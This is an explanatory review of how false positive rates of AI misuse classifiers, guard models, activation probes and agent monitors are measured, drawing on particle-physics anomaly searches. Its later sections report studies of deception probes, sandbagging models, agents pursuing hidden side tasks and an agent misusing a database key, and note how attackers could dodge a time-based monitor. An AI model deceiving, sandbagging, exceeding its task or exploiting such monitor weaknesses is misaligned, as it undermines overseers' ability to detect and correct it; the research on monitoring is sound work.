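With no signal to learn, the classifier gives high scores to an arbitrary set of feature values. Suppose it gives the highest scores to events with both features close to zero. With c = 0.1, a cut that keeps 1% of events in the signal region keeps only 0.37% at each end of the range, so the flat spectrum becomes a broad hump centred on the signal region. If the classifier instead gives the highest scores to events with high values of one feature, the cut keeps 9% of events at one end and 0.04% at the other.

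Their remedy, LaCATHODE, runs the flow forwards instead of backwards. The flow maps each real event to a set of numbers, and the classifier learns to distinguish the mapped signal-region events from random draws from a standard normal distribution. If the flow is accurate, mapped background events follow that same distribution at every mass, so any cut on the classifier's output keeps the same fraction of them at each mass. In principle the classifier loses no discriminating power, because an invertible transformation leaves the density ratio unchanged.

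"Resonant anomaly detection without background sculpting" reports a test of this on the LHC Olympics data. The test kept the most anomalous 1% of background events in the signal region and compared the spectrum of the jets' combined mass before and after the cut. With the original four features, which depend only slightly on that mass, all the methods changed the spectrum by about as much as chance would, though CATHODE's results varied more between training runs than LaCATHODE's. When a tenth of the combined mass was added to two of the features, CATHODE distorted the spectrum severely and LaCATHODE hardly at all. The same happened when the original features were kept and the angle between the jets, which depends strongly on the mass, was added as a fifth.

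The idealized detector also distorted the spectrum, so even a perfect background sample doesn't prevent this failure. LaCATHODE was about as sensitive as CATHODE on the altered features but less sensitive when the angle was included. It also needs an accurate flow, because otherwise the transformed background still depends on the mass.

### The CMS and ATLAS searches

*Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes how CMS applied CATHODE and four other methods to real collisions from 2016 to 2018. The physicists ran CATHODE in eleven overlapping mass windows, generated four background events for every real event in the window, and kept the most anomalous 1%. They divided the data into five parts and scored each part with classifiers trained on the others, because a classifier that scored its own training data could select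 chance clusters it had memorised in the window and create a false peak.

Before looking at the search data, the physicists tested every method on simulated collisions and in a control region. They also took steps to keep the cuts from distorting the mass spectrum. VAE-QR uses a threshold that varies with mass so that the same share of events passes at every mass. For CWoLa Hunting, they reweighted the jets in the mass window to match the momenta of those in the sidebands. Without this reweighting, the cut strongly distorted the simulated mass spectrum.

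They compared the methods on simulated data containing roughly the smallest amount of signal that an ordinary bump hunt could rule out. The table shows how much of one signal each method kept at a false positive rate of 1%. In this signal, each jet consists of two narrower sprays.

| Method | What gives an event a high score | Signal kept |
|---|---|---|
| CATHODE | It resembles real events in the window more than generated background | 50% |
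| QUAK | It resembles a set of simulated signals and not simulated background | about 50% |
| Tag N' Train | Its jets resemble those whose partner jet looks unusual | almost 40% |
| VAE-QR | A network trained on ordinary jets reconstructs its jets badly | 12% |
| CWoLa Hunting | It resembles real events in the window more than real events just outside | too little to be useful |

CATHODE's result corresponds to a significance improvement of 5. For a more complicated signal, all the methods kept between 20% and 40%, and no method was best for both signals. The methods often selected different events, so combining them might work better than using any one alone.

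When CMS gave CATHODE, CWoLa Hunting and Tag N' Train the same features, CATHODE did best because it considers both jets together. Adding b-tagging scores to CATHODE made it better at finding signals that contained b-jets but worse at finding others.

CATHODE's sensitivity also depends on how much signal the data contain, because the classifier learns from that signal. To measure this dependence, the physicists added different amounts of simulated signal to real data and retrained the classifiers five times for each amount. The search found no new particles.

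ATLAS carried out the first search of this kind, using only the masses of the two jets. According to the CMS Collaboration, a more recent ATLAS search extended the method to six features of the jets' internal structure.

### Finding the top quark again

A search can find nothing because there is no particle or because the method missed it. CMS therefore tested its method by trying to rediscover the top quark in real data, without giving the classifier any description of a top quark. Pairs of top quarks made up about 1% of the selected events with a jet mass near the top quark's.

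This test used real events from outside the mass window as background instead of generating them with a flow. The physicists randomly labelled one jet in each event as the first and the other as the second. They used the first jet's mass to define the window, trained the classifier on the second jet's features, and kept the events whose second jet was among the most anomalous 0.1%. Then they looked for a peak in the first jet's mass. The two jets are largely independent in ordinary background, so a cut on one should not distort the mass distribution of the other.

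The method detected top quarks in the two windows that covered the top quark's mass well, with a rough significance of more than 10 standard deviations in each. In a third window, from 65 to 150 GeV, the classifier did not learn to recognise them. The best classifier's significance improvement was only about 15% below that of one trained on labelled simulations.

The physicists also found that the selected jets were heavy, had high b-tagging scores and consisted of three narrower sprays, as expected from a top quark that decays into three quarks. This is good evidence that comparing real samples can reveal a known particle that makes up about 1% of the data. The analysis doesn't test the generated background sample or the search for much rarer signals.

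### A search without a background sample

A flow can also score events directly. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (Bhavishya, Rasineni and Immadi, 2026) trained a flow on 378,278 real collisions that CMS recorded in 2011, using 61 features. It ranked the events by the likelihood the flow assigned them and selected the least likely 0.1%, or 379 events. This rule would select 379 events whether or not the data contained anything new.

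The selected events differed most in the internal structure of their leading jet. The p-values for the differences were as low as 10⁻¹¹⁹, but Bhavishya and colleagues acknowledge that selecting events by their features guarantees differences in those features. They also scored the same events they had trained on.

A scan of the mass spectrum found an excess with a p-value of 0.0006, or about 3.2 standard deviations, after correcting for the number of places searched. The paper does not claim a new particle. The cut may have contributed to the excess, because the mass was one of the flow's inputs. The largest gap between the cumulative mass distributions of selected and other events was 0.27, whereas chance would produce a gap above 0.07 only about 5% of the time. A flow retrained without the combined mass and the leading jet's mass selected 72% of the same events. Without injected signals,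 nobody can tell how likely this method is to find a real particle.

### What a monitor would need

To validate a monitor the same way, a developer would first need a variable to use in place of the mass, one along which benign flags vary smoothly and harmful ones cluster in a narrow range. Time might work, because a coordinated one-day attack would add a peak to the daily number of flags, and the weeks before and after could serve as sidebands.

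Errors in the generated training data would then mostly reduce sensitivity. At a million exchanges a day and an FPR of 0.1%, an attack must add about 160 flags to stand out by 5 standard deviations. If the FPR on real traffic is 0.5%, the attack must add about 350. The developer can see the higher FPR in the flags from ordinary days, without relying on the generator.

However, an attacker who sends ten harmful requests every day produces no peak, and a news story can produce one by prompting harmless questions. The developer would have to check that benign flag rates change smoothly over time, as physicists do for the mass spectrum. The method also shows only that a group of flags contains an excess, which is enough to discover a particle, but a monitor has to decide whether to block each exchange.

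To train a generator as CMS did, the developer would need enough real benign traffic to set the threshold without the generator. When real data are scarce, the developer can still borrow the method's split between generated and real data by training the monitor on generated examples, as long as they measure the false positive rate on real traffic.

Testing with a known signal is easier to copy. A company could leave some of its staff's test attacks out of training, mix them into live traffic, and see how many the monitor flags. This would measure the true positive rate on those attacks but not the false positive rate. Real attackers may also write differently from staff.

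## Misuse classifiers trained on synthetic conversations and run on live traffic

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers largely on generated conversations, sets their thresholds mainly on public ones, and counts refusals in its own traffic. Its published figures therefore show how much a refusal rate measured on generated or public conversations can differ from the rate in live traffic.

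### From a written list to a classifier

The permitted list in Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons constitution is far longer than the restricted list. It has three parts: everyday chemistry, such as baking and soap making; harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting; and all other harmless subjects. Counterfeiting counts as benign because the classifier has only one kind of harm to detect. Some of the harmless entries contain words from the restricted list, such as "Purification of natural gas" and "Increasing concentration when working". Examples like these should make the classifier less likely to react to a word such as "purification" regardless of context.

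They turn the lists into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model trained to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, writes queries for the categories. It then writes harmful and harmless responses to each query.
2. Another model removes any refusals that the first one wrote by accident.
3. Automatic transformations, such as translation, paraphrase and a change of system prompt, multiply the examples while keeping their meaning.
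4. The developers add the pool of harmless material from contractors, then fine-tune one language model to score inputs and another to score outputs.

Because one model writes both classes, many of its artefacts should appear in both and so not help the classifier tell them apart. But the contractors wrote only benign examples, so a classifier could learn to treat signs that a person wrote the text as evidence that it is harmless. It would then flag fewer real users but also fewer real attackers, as in the earlier example that paired generated attacks with real benign messages.

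Some generated benign examples may be too close to harmful content. Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent attacks and accompanying harmless requests, but in preliminary experiments the supposedly harmless requests were too similar to the restricted categories. This material made the training data noisier, so they left it out of the chemical-weapons classifiers.

### From 44% of traffic to 0.38 points

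An early prototype covering several kinds of weapon refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Its developers had prioritized catching attacks in the design and in the choice of thresholds. An improved version covering the same weapons refused about 1.74%.

Sharma and colleagues credit the improvement to a much longer list of harmless content, recalibrated thresholds and more augmentation. They also changed the amount of training data and the training settings, so the contribution of each change is unknown. In one experiment that isolates the effect of the harmless list, they trained the chemical-weapons classifiers with and without the conversations generated from it, keeping the rest of the benign pool in both cases. Including those conversations improved robustness by more than 40%, and removing any one of the list's three parts made the classifiers worse. Better benign data also help a classifier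 catch attacks, because a classifier that gives harmless queries lower scores can use a lower threshold within the same FPR limit.

The input and output thresholds for the final chemical-weapons system were chosen together to catch the most attacks within three limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They could flag at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries, and could add at most 5 percentage points to refusals on the model-written prompts of OR-Bench.

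The finished system raised the refusal rate on random conversations from free and Pro users of Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.59. The researchers also made three classifiers by prompting a larger model, without any training, and all three raised refusals more.

The average conceals large differences between subjects:

| Benign test data | Blocked by the classifiers |
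|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% beyond the model's own refusals |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% beyond the model's own refusals |
| MMLU chemistry (multiple-choice exam questions) | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry (graduate-level questions) | 26.05% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited knowledge of technical chemistry. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same robustness. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on who uses the service. If questions of GPQA difficulty made up 1% of traffic, they alone would contribute about 0.26 points. A university that deployed the same classifier for its chemists could see a far higher rate than the 0.38 points measured on the general public.

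### WildChat as a calibration set

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads each response together with its prompt. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, and finally replaced that first-stage classifier with an activation probe. The table gives the refusal rates they report for the four systems.

| System | Setting on WildChat | Refused in production |
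|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | not given | 0.050% |

Only the first two rows allow a direct comparison between WildChat and production. In the cascade, the second stage receives only what the first stage passes on, about 10% of traffic. The whole cascade therefore flags at most 0.1% of WildChat, so its 0.036% reflects both the first stage's filtering and any difference between the two populations.

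WildChat predicted the first system's production rate to within a factor of 1.4 and the second's to within a factor of 2.6, which is good for a public stand-in. It overestimated both rates, an error users prefer because it means fewer false positives than predicted, but it also means fewer detections. In the earlier Gaussian example, lowering the FPR by a factor of 2.6, from 0.1% to 0.038%, reduces the TPR from 46% to 36%.

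Part of the difference between the production rates of 0.073% and 0.038% may come from the traffic rather than the classifiers. In the attack tests, the first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the second guarded Claude Opus 4. If the same was true in production, the two systems scored different models' responses to different users. According to an appendix, the production rates come from the first week after deployment, which may not be typical.

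Two classifiers with the same refusal rate on WildChat can also behave differently on a narrower population. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and conventional classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. Although WildChat is real data, a developer who needs to know how often a classifier will flag scientists' benign requests has to test it on such requests. The paper suggests that training data "more representative of production traffic" could produce better classifiers, and it also proposes synthetic examples aimed at the intended boundary between permitted and restricted content. The two proposals address different errors, since real traffic has the right mix of users but few borderline cases.

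### Why 0.05% is not a false positive rate

The 0.05% figure comes from a month of shadow deployment that ended on 1 January 2026, during which the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The figure includes correct flags, so it is only an upper limit on the false positive rate.

The 0.1% on WildChat is also a flag rate, although it appears as a false positive rate in one of the paper's captions. Suppose that 0.05% of WildChat conversations really sought help with weapons and the classifier caught 80% of them. Correct flags would account for 0.04 percentage points of the 0.1%, leaving a false positive rate of about 0.06%. If production traffic contained almost no such requests and the classifier treated benign messages the same way there, its flag rate would be about 0.06%. The gap between the WildChat and production flag rates therefore can't be attributed to differences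 in benign traffic until somebody has labelled the flags.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement. The two numbers measure different things:

- The 0.38 points are an increase over what the model refused by itself. The 0.05% includes flags on requests that the model would have refused anyway.
- The older number is a share of conversations and the newer one a share of queries. If a conversation contained five queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 0.25% of conversations would be interrupted.
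- The older classifiers looked only for chemical weapons, whereas the newer work also covers biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

A better comparison is with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuild of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. The final system's refusal rate was about a third lower, but somewhat higher than those of the two intermediate systems. This comparison also needs detection rates, because any operator can lower a refusal rate by raising the threshold.

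### Flagging benign requests on purpose

By mid-2026 Anthropic was accepting many more false alarms on its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block to be surer of blocking the harmful ones. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In terms of the cost formula, it had raised its estimate of the harm from a miss. A retrained classifier released with the update flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but the announcement gives no figure for the increase.

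Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model as a fallback. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, these fallbacks fell by about 85%.

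That percentage gives a rough idea of how the old classifier performed, but not the FPR of either classifier. If the new classifier still catches everything restricted that the old one caught, then at least 85% of the original fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now wants to allow. The company expected something like this, since it had chosen a broad classifier to release the model sooner.

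The definition matters because Anthropic still blocks some legitimate work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design continue to trigger a fallback, since the same knowledge could help someone build a weapon. A vaccine researcher would call that a false alarm, but under the constitution it is a correct flag, so two people could compute very different false positive rates from the same log.

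Tech Jack Solutions, relying on secondary accounts of the launch announcement, reports that Fable 5's classifiers caused a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is a flag rate per session, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% figure, which is per query. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better than its predecessor at avoiding unnecessary refusals, including on difficult requests drawn from production. But a model's own refusals are separate from a classifier's flags, and a user can encounter both.

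### Open guard models

Anyone can download an open guard model and place it in front of a chatbot, so its developers can't know whose traffic it will screen. They test it on public data instead, and the resulting false positive rates are mostly far above 0.1%.

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, tests several versions of a guard that reads a language model's activations. On benign traffic that the paper calls real-world, these versions flagged 2.32% to 2.80% of responses and an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of text queries. Their query rates were lower than those of two Qwen3Guard versions. The test traffic consists of WildChat and Alpaca, and a language model wrote the Alpaca instructions, so part of the "real-world" traffic is synthetic.

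A 4% flag rate would mean 40,000 flags a day on a service with a million daily queries. But PGuard covers 29 categories of harm, a much wider range than Anthropic's weapons classifiers cover. Unless someone first removed the harmful messages from the WildChat sample, some of the flags were correct.

Harder benign prompts produce higher false-positive rates. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) put an 8-billion-parameter guard model in front of a chatbot and measured the share of benign prompts that went unanswered. It was 35% for 400 OR-Bench prompts and 26% for 100 prompts that the researchers matched to harmful ones. The chatbot refused 8% of the matched prompts without the guard, so the guard accounts for about 18 of the 26 percentage points.

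Difficult benign prompts make some guards much worse at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, and others only slightly worse. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports the gap between guards' block rates on harmful and benign requests. For one text guard, the gap was 87 points when the benign requests were ordinary and 22 when they were deliberately difficult. For another, it was 80 and 71. If the harmful requests were the same throughout, the first guard's FPR rose by 65 points and the second's by only 9. Here too, no single correction factor would have worked for both.

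Published summaries often obscure the false positive rate (FPR). *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tests a guard on prompts outside its training data, including benign prompts with harm-related language. It reports a precision of 99.03%, a recall of 96.70% and an FPR of 9.05%. These figures are consistent only if fewer than a tenth of the test prompts were benign. On traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of about 1%.

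The F1 score also depends on the share of harmful examples in the test set. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, scores 99% on HarmBench and 54% on ToxicChat. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, while ToxicChat contains real user messages, most of them harmless. Some of the drop may reflect worse classification, but a smaller share of harmful examples can cause a large drop by itself. A guard with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% has an F1 of 0.86 when half the examples are harmful and 0.65 when 7% are.

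*TRACE* (2026) reports false positive and false negative rates for 18 guards. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced guards, wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe prompts and missed 9.58% of unsafe ones.

A perfect score on a small benign set is weak evidence that a guard's false positive rate is low enough for a busy service. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests guards on harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of attacks. The Granite guard flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, while the paper's own guard flagged none at any level. The reported percentages imply 113 prompts per level, or 339 in all. By the rule of three, zero flags in 339 prompts gives an upper bound of about 0.9% on the false positive rate for prompts of this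 kind, which is nine times a limit of 0.1%.

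## Activation probes and agent monitors tested on model-generated benign examples

A guard model reads text, but an activation probe reads the monitored model's activations, so its developers need benign examples that produce realistic ones.

To train a probe, developers run labelled examples through the monitored model, save the activations from one or more layers, and fit a small classifier to them, leaving the model unchanged. At each token, a layer holds thousands of numbers that encode the text's topic, language, format and style. If a linear probe has more of these numbers than training examples, it can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Success on the training set is therefore no evidence that a probe detects harm. Any recurring feature of the generator's text that shows up in the activations can affect the score through the term log(P0/Q0).

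### Four benign sets for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that score the user's input, not the model's answer. They tested the probes on four kinds of benign prompt. The table shows the results for the probe they selected for further study. The paper gives the sizes of the first and last test sets, and the other two sizes follow from its percentages. The intervals assume that the examples are independent.

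| Benign set | Source | Test examples | FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Mostly user traffic and Gemini training data | 33,132 | 0.7% | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| Short security questions | Curated and labelled by experts | 149 | 6.71% | 3% to 12% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | Synthetic | 61 | 11.48% | 5% to 22% |
| Very long coding prompts | Real queries padded with public code | 812 | 1.23% | 0.6% to 2.3% |

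The false alarm rate for ordinary prompts is the most precise, while the rate for synthetic conversations is based on seven false alarms. The test on ordinary prompts was also the most demanding. The training traffic came from one Google product and the test traffic from another, and the developers chose the threshold on prompts unrelated to coding, then tested it only on coding prompts.

To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted average of error rates. False positives on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on the hard security examples 2. In their list of data splits, however, only ordinary short prompts and short attacks count towards the choice of threshold. The rule therefore comes down to minimising

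50 × FPR + 5 × (1 − TPR)

The best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of 50/5 = 10, as in the earlier cost example. If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, the rule would treat a miss as about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The weight of 2 affects only the overall score used to compare finished probes.

The developers had originally given misses a weight of 1, which moves the best slope to 50. With that weight, the same type of probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.71% of short attacks instead of 8.58%. On the synthetic conversations, its false positive rate was 1.64%, or one false alarm instead of seven. The developers considered the miss rates extremely high and changed the weight.

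### From short prompts to long ones

A probe produces a score at every token, then combines these scores into one. The method of combining them makes little difference on short prompts but a very large one on prompts of 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0% | 87.88% |
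| Highest token score from each of 20 sets of weights, added together | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens (the selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Weighted average over the whole prompt, with long prompts in training | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

Averaging scores across tokens dilutes an attack in a long prompt. A 50-token attack makes up less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average unless its tokens are weighted heavily. Taking the maximum score makes false positives more likely as prompts get longer. If one token in a million of harmless text scores above the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing such a token, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

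A developer who tested the first two probes only on short benign prompts would have measured FPRs of 0.3% and 1.12% and had no warning of either failure. The second probe missed no long attacks, so it might have been usable with a higher threshold for long prompts, but the study applied one threshold to all prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much.

The long benign prompts are partly synthetic, since the developers padded real queries with public code. They padded the long attacks in a similar way, so the padding should not reveal which prompts are attacks. But the FPR of a probe that takes a maximum depends on the most suspicious passage in the prompt, and public code may contain fewer or more such passages than the server logs, contracts and chat histories that users paste in. All the long benign prompts also started as ordinary coding queries,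 so the test doesn't measure how often the selected probe would flag a long but legitimate security review. The probe's 6.71% FPR on short security questions suggests that the rate could be well above 1.23%.

### Probes trained on generated conversations

Unlike Google, which had real traffic to train on, many probe developers have only generated text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes training examples.

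When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for examples, it relied on particular words to signal high or low stakes, and a probe could have learned only those words. They therefore had GPT-4o invent situations first, then write messages for each one in varying tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also trained a classifier that saw only which words a message contained, and removed messages whose stakes were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Developers of other monitors could use the same check, because it needs no real data.

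On mostly human-written test sets, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was good enough to act alone where false positives directly affect users. A probe can still serve as a first filter, since a false alarm then leads only to a second check. Adding just 32 examples from the test population to the training data improved the probes, and the synthetic examples were still useful alongside 256 real ones.

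Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on up to 590 conversations from each of four generators. The probes detected high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instructions, and the test data covered fourteen kinds of conversation. Probes trained on real examples of the same kind as the test data reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. With generated examples of that kind, the AUC levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96 as more examples were added. Showing a language model some samples of the target data and having it write new prompts for the generator raised this level by up to 0.23. Using a few real conversations to guide the generator may therefore improve a probe more than adding thousands of generated ones.

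Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the others, once using only generated conversations and once using only real ones.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC on other kinds, generated data | Median AUC on other kinds, real data |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

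The generated kinds resemble one another more than the real kinds do, at least in the features these probes use. A developer who measured generalisation only on generated data would overestimate it in all three cases. The real data are only partly human, since some replies are templates or rewrites by a language model. Every probe also used a small real set to decide when to stop training. Checkervarty reports no results at a low FPR, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

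Performance on held-out synthetic data can even rank monitors wrongly. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and larger classifiers at Anthropic on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmless, all written by Claude models. Classifiers that retrained only the last layers of a large model had a much higher validation loss than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance, so a developer who selected monitors by validation loss would have rejected them. The researchers think starting from a larger model helped the partly retrained classifiers generalise to unfamiliar inputs.

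The researchers compared monitors by the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates (FPRs) from 0.1% to 10%, with the FPR on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts for half of the result, compared with 9% on a linear scale. The harmless test data included OR-Bench prompts, which look harmful, so the researchers expected much higher FPRs than on typical traffic. This makes the test suitable for comparing monitors but not for predicting how often one would flag ordinary users.

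### When the benign examples are the model's own answers

A misuse probe needs examples of harmless users, whereas a deception probe needs examples of a model being honest. The most relevant honest examples are on-policy, meaning that the monitored model wrote them itself. Text from any other source is off-policy, even if the monitored model reads it as its own earlier answer. If the deceptive examples are on-policy and the honest ones are off-policy, a probe can succeed by detecting who wrote the text rather than whether it is deceptive.

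A popular design avoids this by using the same off-policy text for both classes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Researchers tell the model to act as an honest person or as a deceptive one, insert the beginning of a factual statement such as "The blue whale is the..." as its answer, and record the activations. The probe learns to classify which instruction the model received. Because the answers are identical, the probe can't use their wording to separate the classes.

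Natarajan and colleagues tested such a probe on answers that Gemma 2 9B had written itself. Its average AUC over ten data sets was 0.689. On one set, in which prompts pressured the model to lie about facts it knew, the AUC was 0.374, so an honest answer usually scored higher than a deceptive one. Probes trained on part of each test set reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, which shows that the activations contained the necessary information.

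The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different settings to see what affected AUC. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC on the worst set from 0.374 to 0.697, but the researchers identified the best instructions from the test results. They also cite earlier findings that these probes often flag fiction and role-play. Both are ordinary uses of a chatbot, but a benign class of short factual statements includes neither.

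Style can cause similar errors. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests probes on honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose. Probes trained only on neutral text learned shortcuts that failed when the style changed. Adding a few styles to the training data helped.

### Calibrating a deception probe

A probe that ranks answers well still needs benign examples to show which scores are normal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a "blue team" that looked for models that deliberately underperformed. The team compared its deception probes' scores with those on a small set of benign conversations, seven clearly benign and six ambiguous. Even if a probe flagged none of the 13, its false positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The researchers later replaced the set with the much larger Alpaca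 collection. That reduces the random error, but honest behaviour on Alpaca may still look different from honest behaviour in situations where a model might deceive.

They then shifted the scores so that different models had the same median on the benign set. This makes charts easier to compare, but it would not be enough to set a threshold. In the earlier Gaussian example, matching the medians would reduce the real FPR from 0.56% to 0.25%, still above the intended 0.1%, because the spread of the scores would still be wrong.

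### Does it matter who wrote the training text?

The effect of off-policy training seems to depend on what the probe detects. According to Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues found that how developers generate training text matters most for behaviours, such as deception, that depend on the intent behind a response rather than its surface form.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that off-policy training can work. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the assistant should have known was false. In most conversations, the user asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies truthfully or not. The models they probed had written at most 3% of the conversations. Where a family of examples included answers that a model had generated on its own, they added answers it had not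 generated, so that a probe could not use authorship as a shortcut. They also balanced the classes and controlled for length and the number of messages.

They then tested the probes on agents in simulated computer environments. In some runs, the agent had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The benign examples were every step of the honest runs and the steps before the side task began in the other runs. The agents produced these steps themselves, so a probe trained almost entirely on other models' text had to recognise a model's own normal behaviour. In one set of environments, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

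This is good evidence about how the monitors rank but weak evidence about false alarms in use. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the benign steps in the test, so the measured FPR is 1% by construction. This allows a fair comparison of how much each monitor catches. In a second set of environments with longer runs, asking the agent whether it had done anything the user didn't ask for caused false positives. The researchers switched to asking about "a hidden side task", which suited that test but might not suit an agent that misbehaves in another way. They name false positives as a possible obstacle to realistic deployment.

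In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded nine models carrying out everyday tasks in simulated applications. They replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. Such a probe measures how one model represents another model's report, which may differ from how the model that wrote the report represents it. Because some kinds of deception were rare in the transcripts, they also had Gemini 3.8 Flash write deceptive dialogues for training, each with an honest counterpart and simulated tool results.

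One probe had an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The detection rate changes so steeply in this range that even a small mismatch between the neutral turns used for calibration and those in real use would make a large difference.

### Generated agent runs and the effect of screening

Developers of agent monitors can have a model carry out harmless tasks and treat the runs as benign. In one public set of 550 such coding runs, the name of one tool argument identified every benign run until the developers edited it. Another model then rated each run for suspicion, and the developers replaced the 12 it rated most suspicious. Most of those 12 had used a database key in ways the task did not require.

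Removing such runs can make a monitor's FPR look lower than it is. If screening removes a share d of the benign examples, the original FPR is

FPR = (1 − d) × FPR on kept examples + d × FPR on removed examples

Suppose screening removes 12 of 550 runs and a monitor flags 3 of the remaining 538. Its measured FPR is 0.56%. If it would also have flagged all 12 removed runs, its FPR on the original set is 15/550, or 2.7%, nearly five times as high. The bias is worst when the screening model and the monitor respond to the same features of a run, which is likely if both are language models with similar instructions.

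One reason for screening is that an agent that misuses a database key has arguably done something wrong, even if nobody asked it to, and a monitor should not be penalized for flagging it. But agents will do such things in real use, and someone will have to spend time on each flag. A developer can address both concerns by reporting the FPR with and without the removed runs, and having people label the removed runs by hand.

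The same bias can affect tests on human-written data. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each test message from 1 to 10 and discarded those rated 4 to 7, along with any that GPT-4o was unsure about. Their FPR of 1% therefore applies to messages with clearly low stakes. If a fifth of an operator's benign messages were ambiguous and the probe flagged 5% of those, the overall FPR would be 1.8%.

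### False alarms per step and per run

An agent monitor can raise a false alarm at any step. With a false positive rate of 1% per step and independent errors, 22% of harmless 25-step runs would trigger at least one false alarm. Errors within a run are probably correlated, because an unusual but harmless task may look suspicious throughout, so the true share would be lower. A developer can measure this share directly by counting the harmless runs with at least one flag.

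The few figures from real agent traffic use different units, too. Anthropic's 0.4% for Claude Code's auto mode is a rate per action. At that rate, a third of harmless sessions with 100 checked actions would have at least one action blocked if the errors were independent. The moderate-severity alerts from OpenAI's internal coding monitor amount to roughly 0.01% of trajectories or less. That figure includes correct alerts and comes from OpenAI's own staff, whose ordinary work may be quite different from its customers' work.
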